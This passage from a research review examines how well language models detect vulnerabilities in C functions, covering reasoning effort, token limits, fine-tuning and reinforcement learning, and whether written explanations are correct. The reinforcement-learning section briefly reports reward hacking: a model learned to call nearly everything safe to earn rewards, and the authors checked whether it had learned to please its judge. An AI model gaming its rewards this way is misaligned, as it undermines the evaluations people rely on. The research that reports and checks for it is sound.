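The reasoning model has the higher net score in every row, but only the Olmo and DeepSeek differences exceed two standard errors. The two DeepSeek models also come from different generations, so reasoning may not be the only cause. F1 can be misleading here. For Phi-4-mini and Foundation-Sec, it rose by about 0.18, mainly because the reasoning versions flagged twice as many functions.

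Reasoning seems to help much less with vulnerability detection than with other work on code. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on several programming tasks, including predicting a program's output from its input, or the reverse. In a related robustness test, seven of these models ran with reasoning enabled and nine ran without it. On the prediction task, the seven averaged 95% and the nine averaged 54%. On vulnerability detection with PrimeVul, they averaged 59% and 56%.

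Results varied widely between individual models. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 50.5% on vulnerability detection, while Gemma 3 27B, a non-reasoning model, scored 62.0%. Accuracy also depends on how often a model flags code as vulnerable and on the share of vulnerable functions in the test, so the 3-point difference between the two groups of models is weak evidence that reasoning helps. Models that could follow a program's execution almost perfectly were often poor at judging whether the program was safe.

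### Does longer reasoning help the same model?

Changing the amount of reasoning within one model is a cleaner test, because the model's size and training stay the same. Li and colleagues did this with o3-mini, which used roughly 500, 1,000 and 5,000 tokens of reasoning at its low, medium and high effort settings. Accuracy rose with each increase, but going from medium to high effort added less than 5 percentage points while using about five times as many tokens. The test covered three weakness groups with 50 pairs each, so a gain of that size is less than two standard errors.

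The researchers also took a 14B reasoning model that normally reasoned for about 1,000 tokens and forced it to continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever it finished. Accuracy rose by at most 3 points as the reasoning approached 2,000 tokens, then fell below its starting level. The model began to reverse correct findings, so it missed more vulnerabilities. Beyond 4,000 tokens, it often just repeated itself.

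Running the model several times and taking the majority verdict worked better. For two of the three weakness groups, accuracy generally kept rising as the number of answers increased to three, five and eight. Voting combines several independent attempts, so it matters less if one of them switches from a correct verdict to a wrong one.

Li and colleagues then looked at patched functions on which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, disagreed. R1 correctly cleared 16 functions that V3 flagged, but V3 correctly cleared 21 that R1 flagged. The two models tended to make different mistakes:

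- V3 overlooked the patch in 6 of its 16 false alarms, while R1 did so in only 2 of 21.
- In 6 of its false alarms, R1 first reached the right conclusion and then changed it. V3 never did this.

Both models were prompted to analyse the code step by step. In two cases, V3 did little more than restate the code before giving its verdict, so step-by-step prompting does not always produce real analysis in a model that does not reason by default.

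Pinzger and colleagues ran similar tests on more recent models. In their system, one agent looks for statements that an attacker might exploit, and a second reviews each of them. At every level of reasoning effort, the agents received security-specific instructions to trace where data comes from, find the sensitive operations it reaches and look for checks along the way.

Turning reasoning on clearly improved DeepSeek V4.1's results in the first stage. On a sample of 49 pairs, the share of vulnerable functions in which the model found an exploitable statement rose from 59% to 73%. Precision also rose, from 0.05 to 0.12, so the model was not simply listing more statements. In this test, security-specific instructions were not a substitute for built-in reasoning. Raising the reasoning effort from high to maximum increased the share to 78%, but precision fell to 0.10 and the model used 2.6 times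 as many tokens.

The second stage gave mixed results. The table shows in how many vulnerable functions each model confirmed the right statement and explained it correctly.

| Model | Change in reasoning effort | Functions, less → more effort |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 | None → medium | 51 → 52 of 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Medium → extra high | 22 → 36 of 49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium → extra high | 131 → 146 of 200 |

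Qwen 3.8 did not find more vulnerabilities with reasoning, but it made fewer mistakes about which statements were exploitable. Its precision on the vulnerable functions rose from 0.32 to 0.43. Sonnet 5.5 improved most, but at extra-high effort it only matched Opus 5.5 at medium effort and cost three times as much.

These counts do not include false alarms on patched functions. Pinzger and colleagues give pair results at two effort levels only for Opus 5.5:

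| Opus 5.5 effort | Pair-correct, % | Both flagged, % | Both cleared, % | Reversed, % | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 39.0 | 49.5 | 9.0 | 2.5 | 36.5 |
| Extra high | 42.0 | 51.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 39.5 |

The 3-point gain is well within sampling noise and came at 3.5 times the cost. Even with extra-high effort, the model flagged the patched version in 54% of pairs. Pinzger and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences could also come from variation between runs.

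*SWE-Test* (2026) used a different task, in which a model investigates vulnerabilities by predicting program inputs. With feedback on its attempts, GLM-5.1 succeeded in 25% of trials at low effort, 28% at medium and 38% at high. Without feedback, the rates were 7%, 3% and 18%. Success was highest at high effort in both cases, but with only 60 trials per setting, neither gain from low to high effort is statistically clear.

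### When the model runs out of space

Researchers usually limit how many tokens a model can write, and a low limit can make step-by-step prompting look worse than it is. Suppose a model answers a direct question about `strip_newline` with "yes" and then explains why. If the limit cuts off the explanation, the response still contains the verdict. With a step-by-step prompt, the verdict comes last, so the same limit can cut it off, and the model gets no credit even if its reasoning was leading to the right answer.

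Dropping unfinished answers does not make the comparison fair. Long or complicated functions probably need more reasoning, so their step-by-step answers would be left unfinished and dropped more often. The step-by-step prompt would then be scored on easier functions than the direct question.

Reasoning models can run out of space even when the prompt asks for the verdict first, because their built-in reasoning comes before the visible answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk measured how often this happened:

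| Model | Token limit | Answers without a verdict line, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,024 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4,096 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32,768 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4,096 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32,768 | 0.6 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reached the limit of 32,768 tokens in 10% of its answers.

Missing verdicts reduce scores especially in pair tests, which need two verdicts per pair. If 19.3% of answers lacked a verdict at random and each function had only one answer, 65% of pairs (0.807²) would have both verdicts, and the other 35% could not count as correct.

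The measured effect on GPT-5.2's score was smaller. On 90 pairs, its pair-correct score was 6.7% (six pairs) with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 8.9% (eight pairs) with a limit of 32,768. The 95% interval for this 2.2-point gain runs from −2.2 to +6.7, so the extra space may have helped a little or not at all. GPT-5.2 also got so few pairs right with either limit that missing verdicts could not lower its score much, but they could lower a better detector's score more.

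PrimeVul's released settings for step-by-step prompts include a limit of 1,024 tokens, and Steenhoek et al. and Lu and Lagaisse both set lower limits. Results under such limits are weak evidence about models that need thousands of tokens to reach a verdict.

### Does it help to ask a reasoning model for steps?

Zibaeirad and Vieira ran the closest test. Their ten models included the 7B and 32B versions of DeepSeek-R1, which both reason by default. If step-by-step prompting were redundant for such models, they should gain less from it than models that don't reason by default.

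The main results cannot settle this because of the likely scoring error. The two R1 models do not fit the pattern of halved scores as closely as the eight ordinary models, so it is unclear whether their scores need the same correction. This makes a large difference for the 32B version:

| Treatment of R1 32B's direct score on patched code | Direct question, average % | Think & Verify, average % | Change, points |
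|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 51.6 | 59.2 | +7.6 |
| Doubled | 70.8 | 59.2 | −11.6 |

The 7B version improved either way, by about 20 points with the published score or 10 with the doubled one.

The small set of vulnerabilities from 2025 does not show the same error. These are the average accuracies on vulnerable and patched code:

| Prompt | R1 7B, % | R1 32B, % | Eight ordinary models, % |
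|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 65.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| CoT | 50.0 | 60.0 | 51.9 |
| Think | 70.0 | 60.0 | 54.4 |
| Think & Verify | 57.5 | 65.0 | 58.8 |

With Think & Verify, the ordinary models gained about 14 points on average and the two R1 models about 4. We would expect this if the prompt partly duplicated reasoning that the R1 models already did. But one R1 model improved and the other got worse. With about 20 vulnerabilities, the standard error of each change is around 11 points, so the results are also compatible with equal gains for both kinds of model.

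A better test would ask one model about the same pairs with its reasoning on and off, and with and without security-specific steps in the prompt. It would also leave enough space for the verdict and report the net score. None of these studies did this. Pinzger and colleagues changed the reasoning effort but kept their instructions the same, and Cichoń and Dmitruk used a single prompt for all 68 models. Their results cover Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek V4.1 and GPT-5.2, but do not show whether a different prompt would have helped. None of the function-level studies includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4.

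## How does step-by-step prompting compare with fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning works much better than step-by-step reasoning alone when a model has to tell vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones. When the model has to tell a vulnerable function from its patched version, training on labels helps only slightly, if at all. Training on written reasoning roughly tripled a small model's score in its developers' tests, but in an independent yes-or-no test, the trained model did worse than the version without this training.

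Fine-tuning can use labels alone or labels with written reasoning. With written reasoning, the model learns to write an analysis before its verdict, so the prompt no longer needs an instruction to reason step by step.

### Training on labels

Nong and colleagues compared fine-tuning with VSP, their prompt containing 20 worked examples of security-specific steps. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, the strongest open model in their preliminary tests, on 330,492 labeled examples. On PrimeVul-Full, the tuned model reached an F1 of 0.303 when asked directly. The untuned model scored 0.167 when asked directly and 0.211 with VSP. On the other four datasets, the untuned model with VSP had a higher F1 than the tuned model.

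Neither result settles which approach is better. VSP had an advantage on the four narrower datasets because its examples covered the weakness types in the test. On one of these, the zero-day set, a higher F1 may only reflect flagging more code as vulnerable. The tuned model had an advantage on PrimeVul-Full, where recognising risky kinds of code is often enough to do well.

After Ding and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on labels, it got only 1.24% of PrimeVul's pairs right (7 of 564), down from about 6% with either prompt. Its net score was therefore at most 1.2. The score had also been near zero with the prompts, so GPT-3.5 could barely distinguish the two versions in each pair with or without training.

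Ding and colleagues fine-tuned open 7B models, which got 1.6% to 3.0% of pairs right and labeled both versions safe in 84% to 88%. One likely reason is that only about 3% of the functions in PrimeVul are vulnerable, so a model in training is usually right if it answers "safe". Steenhoek and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2 7B and saw little change.

### What a model learns from labels

A training label marks `strip_newline` as vulnerable but doesn't include the reason. If the safe functions in the training data do unrelated things, the model can predict most labels correctly from surface features that the patched version of `strip_newline` also has.

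Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, tested for this problem, which they call the Semantic Trap. They merged DiverseVul, PrimeVul and the C and C++ parts of CVEfixes, then built two datasets with the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. For safe code, one dataset used 19,418 patched versions of those functions, and the other used the same number of unrelated functions. They used 90% of each dataset for training and 10% for testing, and kept functions from the same commit in the same set.

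They trained five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset, once on labels alone and once on labels with written reasoning. Their method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller trainable matrices, giving *W* + *BA*. With their rank of 8, adapting a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix requires training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

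The table shows averages over the five models, calculated from the published recall and false positive rates.

| Safe code in training | Safe code in test | Training | Vulnerable functions flagged, % | Safe functions flagged, % | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | Labels only | 83.4 | 24.7 | 58.7 |
| Unrelated | Unrelated | With reasoning | 58.2 | 25.6 | 32.6 |
| Unrelated | Patched | Labels only | 97.3 | 94.6 | 2.7 |
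| Unrelated | Patched | With reasoning | 60.4 | 55.8 | 4.5 |
| Patched | Patched | Labels only | 70.5 | 61.0 | 9.5 |
| Patched | Patched | With reasoning | 52.4 | 46.9 | 5.5 |
| Patched | Unrelated | Labels only | 76.2 | 75.7 | 0.5 |
| Patched | Unrelated | With reasoning | 53.2 | 51.1 | 2.1 |

Models trained on labels and unrelated safe code did well on similar code, with a net score of 59. On patched code, they flagged 95% of the safe functions as vulnerable and their net score fell to 3, because they had learned what code in security fixes tends to look like, and a function looks much the same after it is patched.

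This failure doesn't show up in F1 scores. On patched code, these models had an average F1 of 0.73, higher than the 0.65 of the models trained on patched code. But more than half of the functions in the test are vulnerable, so a model that flagged every function as vulnerable would also score about 0.73.

Training on patched code raised the net score on patched code to 9.5, so the models learned something about how the vulnerable and patched versions differ. It did not help with ordinary safe code, where the net score was close to zero. A model that had learned to find flaws should do reasonably well on both kinds of safe code. These models may instead have learned to spot signs that a programmer had recently added a check, and most ordinary safe code lacks those signs.

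Some of the difficulty comes from DiverseVul's many wrong labels. When a harmless function is labeled "vulnerable", neither the original nor the patched version contains the flaw, so even a perfect detector could not tell them apart. The low scores on patched code are therefore only partly due to how the models learn.

Huang and colleagues found two more signs that models trained on labels alone rely on surface features. First, they edited the test functions without changing what the code does, for example by renaming functions, inserting code that never runs, or adding comments and spaces. These edits lowered F1 by 3.9 to 7.2 points in the label-trained models, while models trained on reasoning mostly lost about one point or less.

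Second, the models did better when the patch had changed more of the code. After training on labels, Qwen3-8B had a net score of 8 on the pairs whose versions were most alike and 28 on those that differed most. With reasoning, its score rose only from 6 to 12. Huang and colleagues caution that small changes are harder for any reviewer to judge, and the correlation between similarity and correct verdicts was weak in all five models (below 0.1 in absolute value).

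Zibaeirad and Vieira examined fine-tuning for systems software in *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026). On their pairs, according to Cichoń and Dmitruk, every model from 4 billion parameters up to GPT-4.1 mini averaged 49% to 54% accuracy because it tended to give both versions in a pair the same answer.

Older tools did not detect vulnerabilities reliably either. Semgrep, which searches code for known patterns, found at most 0.3% of the vulnerabilities, and a neural detector called DeepWukong labelled every sample safe. GraphCodeBERT, a small code model, reached an F1 of about 0.62 on functions short enough to fit its input limit. Flagging every function as vulnerable would score higher, at 0.67, when half of them are.

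### Reasoning with and without training

Huang and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning. This model reasons by default, so the comparison shows how much fine-tuning adds to step-by-step reasoning. Each fine-tuned version in the table was trained on the same kind of safe code it was tested on.

| Qwen3-8B | Patched code: vulnerable / safe flagged, % | Net score | Unrelated code: vulnerable / safe flagged, % | Net score |
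|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, reasoning | 28.2 / 24.8 | 3.4 | 27.2 / 20.0 | 7.2 |
| Tuned with reasoning | 49.3 / 43.0 | 6.4 | 61.2 / 26.7 | 34.5 |
| Tuned on labels only | 72.4 / 62.5 | 9.9 | 84.4 / 22.8 | 61.6 |

On unrelated code, training with reasoning and training on labels both produced gains far too large to be sampling error. On patched code, training with reasoning raised F1 from 0.38 to 0.54, but mainly because the model flagged more functions, both vulnerable and patched. The net score rose by only 3 points, with a standard error of about 2 points given the test's roughly 2,500 vulnerable and 1,900 patched functions. Training on labels raised the net score by 6.5 points, a clearer but still modest gain.

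Training with reasoning did worse than training on labels alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that has to write an argument calls code safe when it cannot complete the argument. That explains why recall fell, but it does not fully explain the lower net score. A model that only flagged code less often would also raise fewer false alarms, yet the false positive rate on unrelated code hardly changed.

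Another possible cause is the quality of the reasoning. Huang and colleagues gave a stronger model, such as GPT-5.4, the correct label, the weakness type and the developer's commit message, and had it write the explanations. The tuned model was then trained to reproduce these explanations from the code alone. If the commit message mentioned an attacker-controlled length, for example, the explanation could present this as fact even though nothing in the function showed it.

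The tuned models' errors are consistent with this but do not prove it. Huang and colleagues had another model compare each wrong analysis with the reference explanation and identify the main error. When Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on unrelated code and tested on patched code, 32% of its false alarms came from misreading the order in which code runs and 18% from false claims about library functions. Among the vulnerabilities it missed, these causes accounted for only 6% and 5%.

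### Training on checked reasoning

In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) tested whether the source of the reasoning matters by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons by default, on reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who varied the length of a model's reasoning.)

In one version of the training data, the larger model was given the answer before it wrote its explanation. In the other, it analysed the code without help, up to eight times per function, and a judge model discarded any analysis that missed the real cause. Training on the second version gave about three times the pair-correct score of the first. Models trained on the first version invented CVE numbers and reported flaws that were not in the code. Keeping only the answers from that version improved the score by 37%, which agrees with Huang and colleagues'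 finding that poor reasoning was worse than none.

The researchers then used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model learns from scores on its own answers.

1. The model writes several analyses of the same function.
2. A judge model compares each one with the CVE description and the patch, and gives it a reward *r*.
3. Each analysis gets an advantage *A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
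4. Training makes analyses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose two of eight analyses of `strip_newline` are right and get a reward of +1, and the other six are wrong and get −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so the right ones have an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the function. The first stage matters because, without it, the small model rarely produced a correct analysis to learn from, and reinforcement learning worked much less well. Too much of the first stage also hurt, because the model's analyses became too similar. Starting reinforcement learning after five passes through the data gave a final score 9% lower than starting after three.

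The results also depended on what was rewarded. When the judge rewarded only a correct yes or no, the model performed worse than before reinforcement learning, because lucky guesses with bad reasoning counted as successes. When the judge rewarded the correct weakness type, the model learned to call nearly everything safe, because that earned rewards more easily.

The reward that worked best was *R* = 0.4 × *type* + 0.2 × *location* + 0.4 × *explanation*, where the type score is +1 or −1 and the other two are 0, 0.5 or 1. An analysis of `strip_newline` that identified an out-of-bounds access, pointed to line 3 and explained the empty string would score the full 1.0. One that gave the right type, the wrong line and half an explanation would score 0.6. One with the wrong type would score −0.4.

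*VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained the same small model with a similar reward, but gave more weight to vulnerable functions, because recognising a flaw is harder than saying there is none, and to functions the model usually got wrong. Together, these two changes raised pair-correct from 19.9% to 22.6%.

Both studies used the same 985 test pairs, which are more recent than the training pairs. The models saw each function together with related code, such as the functions it calls. The results in the table are averages over eight answers per function, and the net scores are calculated from the other columns.

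| Model | Extra training for detection | Pair-correct, % | Reversed, % | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 7.45 | 3.76 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Checked reasoning | 14.95 | 2.97 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-4B (MARCO) | Reinforcement learning, rewards for correct labels | 11.52 | 1.61 | 9.9 |
| OpenVul 4B | Checked reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 21.08 | 5.08 | 16.0 |
| VULPO-4B | Checked reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 22.60 | 6.24 | 16.4 |
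| VulnLLM-R 7B | Reasoning | 5.08 | 3.57 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 21.55 | 5.61 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | None | 22.50 | 1.95 | 20.6 |

Training on checked reasoning doubled the small model's pair-correct score, and reinforcement learning then raised it to the level of DeepSeek-V3.1, which is about 150 times larger. DeepSeek-V3.1 still had a higher net score because it reversed the labels in far fewer pairs. A small model this close to DeepSeek-V3.1 could be useful to an organisation that cannot send its code to an outside service. The training is also affordable, since OpenVul's reinforcement learning took about 384 GPU-hours.

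These scores are not comparable with scores from yes-or-no pair tests because the grading was different. A judge model decided whether each answer identified the known flaw, and an answer that called vulnerable code vulnerable for the wrong reason did not count as correct. On patched code, an answer counted as correct if it called the function safe or reported a different flaw.

The same judge supplied the rewards in training, so the model could have learned to give answers that this judge favors. To check, the researchers had a different model judge the answers. OpenVul's score fell only from 21.1% to 20.9%, and VULPO-4B's from 22.6% to 22.3%. They also tested VULPO-4B on 31 pairs from after every model's training cutoff. It did better than DeepSeek-R1 and about as well as DeepSeek-V3.1. But each pair is worth about 3 percentage points, so this test provides only weak evidence about new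 vulnerabilities.

Results can depend heavily on who runs the test, as with VulnLLM-R. Its developers report in *VulnLLM-R* (2025) that it was the first small specialised model to beat leading commercial reasoning models at this task. But in the table above, which comes from a competing group, it did worse than a smaller model with no special training. VulnLLM-R's developers also built an agent that retrieves related code for the model, and used it to find 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

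### An independent test with a different result

Cichoń and Dmitruk included seven security-tuned models in their test of 1,000 pairs, where each model gives a yes-or-no verdict on the function alone. The last row shows the untuned version of OpenVul.

| Model | Flag rate, % | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| VulnLLM-R 7B | 68 | 3.8 |
| OpenVul 4B | 96 | 3.2 |
| Foundation-Sec 8B Reasoning | 89 | 1.9 |
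| DeepHat 7B | 100 | 0.3 |
| Foundation-Sec 1.1 8B Instruct | 17 | −0.6 |
| Foundation-Sec 8B Instruct | 46 | −1.9 |
| WhiteRabbitNeo 2.5 7B | 65 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 40 | 9.6 |

None of the seven models scored above 4. All except OpenVul and VulnLLM-R are broader security models, so those five provide little evidence about the effect of training specifically for detection. More surprisingly, OpenVul's net score was 6 points below the untuned model's, a difference of more than three standard errors. Its F1 was still much higher (0.67 against 0.50) because it flagged almost everything.

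Further training can improve results on this test, even without a special focus on vulnerabilities. The base version of Qwen3-8B, trained only on large amounts of text, scored −1.7. The finished version, which also had general training in following instructions and reasoning, scored 12.2.

The most likely reason OpenVul's results differ is that the two tests score reports of flaws other than the patched one differently. Suppose a model reads the patched `strip_newline` and answers that it is vulnerable because `line` might be a null pointer. The developers' test counts this answer as correct because it does not report the flaw that the patch fixed, while the yes-or-no test counts it as a false alarm. If OpenVul's rewards also treated such answers as correct, training did little to discourage the model from reporting other flaws, which would explain its flag rate of 96%.

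This would also mean that both results can be right. In the developers' test, OpenVul identified the known flaw in 26% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly reported it in 10% of the patched ones. The untuned model's rates were 9% and 5%. Fine-tuning thus seems to have made the model better at identifying particular flaws but almost useless for judging whether a function is vulnerable at all. Some of the other flaws OpenVul reports in patched functions may be real, because nobody has checked that those functions are free of them.

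Two other differences between the tests may have contributed. OpenVul trained on functions accompanied by related code, and it may be more likely to call a function vulnerable when that code is missing. The required answer format also hurt VulnLLM-R, which left out the verdict line in 27% of its answers. When other models extracted the verdicts from its full answers, its pair-correct score rose from 7% to 12%. The format cannot explain OpenVul's result, because OpenVul almost always gave a readable verdict.

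Overlap between training and test data is also an unlikely explanation, because any overlap should have helped OpenVul. About 42% of the pairs in the independent test came from PrimeVul, which was also a source of OpenVul's training data.

Researchers could find out which difference matters most by giving OpenVul and the untuned Qwen3-4B the same pairs, with and without the related code, and scoring every answer both ways. They could also give the untuned model worked examples of security-specific steps. The OpenVul and VULPO studies compared their trained models only with zero-shot prompts, so they do not show how much of the gain a better prompt could have achieved without training.

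## Are the written steps correct, and does the verdict depend on them?

The written steps often contain errors, even when the verdict is right. In a test of ten models on known vulnerabilities, about 30% of correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation. It is harder to tell whether the verdict depends on the steps. The direct test would be to change one step and see whether the verdict changes, but most of the evidence only compares explanations with verdicts.

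### Errors in 300 explanations

Steenhoek and colleagues read 300 responses, covering 100 programs, in which one of their 14 models had called a function vulnerable. Three authors independently checked the responses for errors in finding the relevant statements, understanding them and connecting the facts. They found no errors in 44% of the responses.

The table shows how often a response was wrong about a particular kind of code when it discussed that kind.

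| Kind of code | Responses with an error |
|---|---|
| Bounds or NULL check | 80 of 159 (50%) |
| String operation | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| Arithmetic | 8 of 96 (8%) |
| Pointer operation | 9 of 147 (6%) |
| Allocating or freeing memory | 4 of 81 (5%) |
| Index operation | 1 of 60 (2%) |

A bounds check confirms that an index or size is within its limits, as `len > 0` does in the patched `strip_newline`. A NULL check confirms that a pointer is not NULL before the program uses it. Such checks usually follow predictable patterns, and conventional analysis tools find them easily, but the models often missed them. StarChat, for example, flagged a function for using an unchecked pointer, although the check was three lines earlier. A model that misses such checks will tend to flag patched functions too.

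Logical errors were much rarer. The raters found 28, of which half were conclusions that did not follow and half were contradictions. They also found 31 cases in which the model invented facts, recited memorised material or repeated itself.

The sample contains only "vulnerable" verdicts, which probably makes checks look harder than they are. These models performed near chance on balanced data, so about half of their warnings were false alarms. A false alarm on patched code often means the model misjudged the patch. The sample also leaves out the reasoning behind missed vulnerabilities.

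### A false alarm that may not be one

GPT-4 made one of the published arithmetic errors. The function it was checking reads two numbers from its input, rejects either if it is below 0 or above 32,766, adds 1 to each, and requests memory for a table of pointers with those dimensions. If the table's size does not fit in a 32-bit number, it wraps around to a smaller value and the program sets aside too little memory. Developers had added the limits on the two numbers to prevent this.

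GPT-4 noticed the limits but concluded that values close to them could still cause an overflow. Steenhoek and colleagues rated this a false alarm because, by their calculation, even the largest table fits. Whether it does depends on the size of a pointer:

- With 4-byte pointers, the largest table takes 32,767 × 32,767 × 4 = 4,294,705,156 bytes, just under the 32-bit limit of 4,294,967,296.
- With 8-byte pointers, which most current computers use, it takes 8,589,410,312 bytes, about twice the limit.

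The paper multiplies by 8, but the result it prints in hexadecimal equals 4,294,443,016, the value left when the second product wraps round in 32 bits. GPT-4's warning would therefore be right on a system with 8-byte pointers if the allocation function accepts only a 32-bit size.

GPT-4 still did not do the multiplication, the one step that could have settled whether the overflow occurs. Its explanation included the overflow but no number to support it. The case also shows that expert raters can make mistakes about the steps they are grading. One doubtful rating hardly affects the totals, since arithmetic accounts for only 8 of the errors.

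### Correcting one step

Because checks caused the most trouble, Steenhoek and colleagues tried giving the models the facts they were missing. A static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, noted where a pointer might become NULL, where the function used it and where the function checked it. The researchers removed wrong notes by hand and added the rest to a step-by-step prompt for one type of flaw, the use of a NULL pointer. The prompt gave four instructions:

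1. Identify where pointers are likely to be NULL.
2. Identify which of these pointers the function uses.
3. Set aside the uses that the function checks and handles.
4. Call the function vulnerable if any unchecked use remains.

If the notes are accurate, this is close to looking up the answer. In a sample of 198 responses from six models, errors about checks fell by 15% to 70% for Code Llama, MagiCoder and Mistral. But these three models still missed 23% to 67% of the checks, and detection did not improve significantly.

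A large improvement in one step can have a small effect on the verdict when several steps have to succeed. Suppose a model finds the relevant statements 90% of the time, reads the check correctly 50% of the time and connects the facts correctly 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, all three are right in 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 27% of cases. If the model reads the check correctly 80% of the time instead, the total rises to 43%. If a faulty analysis still gives the right yes-or-no answer half the time, this 30-point improvement raises verdict accuracy by only about 8 points, from 63.5% to 71.6%, which a small test could easily miss.

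Steenhoek and colleagues suspect that other steps, such as reasoning about how variables relate to each other, limited the models' performance. In their own count, only 9% of responses contained an error of logic, which seems to weigh against this explanation. However, the count may understate how hard such reasoning is, because a model that overlooks a check never has to work out whether the check is sufficient.

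Alternatively, the models may have used the notes to write better steps but reached their verdicts in much the same way as before. The published totals are consistent with either explanation. One way to distinguish them would be to check how often the verdict was correct in responses where every step was correct.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

A model can easily answer a yes-or-no question correctly by luck. Nong and colleagues checked in their 2026 study whether a model's reasoning captured the behaviour that makes the code vulnerable and correctly justified the answer. With existing prompts, only 4% to 14% of all the reasoning was correct. The reasoning was consistently wrong when the answer was wrong, and it was also wrong for 16.5% to 69.3% of the correct answers.

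These ranges combine detecting a vulnerability, naming its type and repairing it, so they are not error rates for detection alone. Nong and colleagues found that lucky answers were more likely in easier tasks such as detection than in repair, which makes sense because a model can guess a correct verdict much more easily than a working patch. The figure for detection is therefore more likely to be near the top of the range than the bottom.

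When models gave the right answer, their reasoning was also correct 50% to 94% of the time with VSP, a prompt containing worked examples of security-specific steps, and 31% to 83% of the time with existing prompts. The low ends of the two ranges may come from different models or tasks, as may the high ends, so the differences between them don't show how much any particular model improved.

Part of the improvement may also be in presentation. VSP's examples lead a model to write down the facts the researchers were looking for, while a model given a plain question may have identified the same facts but left them out of its answer. The figures are therefore weaker evidence that the underlying analysis improved, though VSP's explanations are probably more useful to a human reviewer either way.

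### Scoring a verdict by its stated cause

Checking explanations by hand is slow, so researchers tried early on to automate it. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah et al., 2023) introduced SecLLMHolmes, an evaluation framework that compared models' explanations with human-written summaries. It used GPT-4 as a judge alongside two measures of shared wording, BLEU and ROUGE. Shared wording is a crude guide to correctness, since "the length check is present" and "the length check is missing" differ by one word but have opposite meanings.

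Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, used a newer judge, GPT-5, and more detailed references. They tested six standard models and four reasoning models on 114 CVEs and their patched versions with two prompts, collecting 4,560 answers. One prompt asked whether the code was vulnerable and why, and the other also named the weakness type to look for. The team then rescored each verdict based on the cause the model gave.

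| Version | Model's answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Flagged, right cause | Found |
| Vulnerable | Flagged, wrong cause | Missed |
| Vulnerable | Cleared | Missed |
| Patched | Cleared | Correct |
| Patched | Flagged for the flaw that the patch fixed | False alarm |
| Patched | Flagged for something else | Correct |

In one study, 30.3% of correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning (36.4% in an earlier version of the paper). A model that judges a patched function not vulnerable gets credit whatever its reasoning, so the scoring misses some of these cases.

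The result depends heavily on GPT-5, which both judged the models' reasoning and compiled the reference explanations from CVE descriptions, code changes and developers' discussions. Two of the authors reviewed the references when GPT-5 had low confidence or could not reconcile its sources. They also checked 100 of the others and found the stated cause supported in every one. They then reviewed 400 of GPT-5's judgments. GPT-5 was wrong in 9% of cases where it had rejected a model's reasoning and 1.5% of those where it had accepted it, so it tended to be slightly too strict. If the same error rates apply to the correct verdicts, the share with wrong reasoning falls only from 30.3% to about 29% (0.303 × 0.91 + 0.697 × 0.015).

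Requiring the right cause as well as the right verdict lowered scores for both reasoning and standard models. Among the reasoning models, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each had an F1 above 0.6 for the verdict alone and below 0.5 when the cause also had to be right. Among the standard models, Llama 3.1 8B fell below 0.1.

F1 is less misleading here than when only verdicts are scored, because a model can no longer raise it by flagging functions for arbitrary reasons. But a model that names the right flaw in every vulnerable function and then reports the same flaw in every patched one would still score 0.67. The pair results avoid this problem by counting only pairs in which the model reasons correctly about both versions. Even Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did so in fewer than 30% of pairs.

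Lu and colleagues also tested all ten models on short synthetic programs. They made a second version of these programs using 26 kinds of edit that don't change a program's behaviour, and left the lines responsible for the flaw untouched. The figures below are average F1 scores, which count a detection as correct only if the model identifies the right cause.

| Prompt | Models | Original code | Edited code |
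|---|---|---|---|
| No weakness type named | Six standard | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| No weakness type named | Four reasoning | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Weakness type named | Six standard | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Weakness type named | Four reasoning | 0.91 | 0.72 |

The reasoning models did much better, but this is partly a difference in size. Three of the standard models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the smallest reasoning model has 32 billion. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 is fairer because they are the same size. With no weakness type named, V3 scored 0.52 on the original code and 0.12 on the edited code, while R1 scored 0.75 and 0.58. This suggests that built-in reasoning makes explanations sounder and less sensitive to irrelevant changes.

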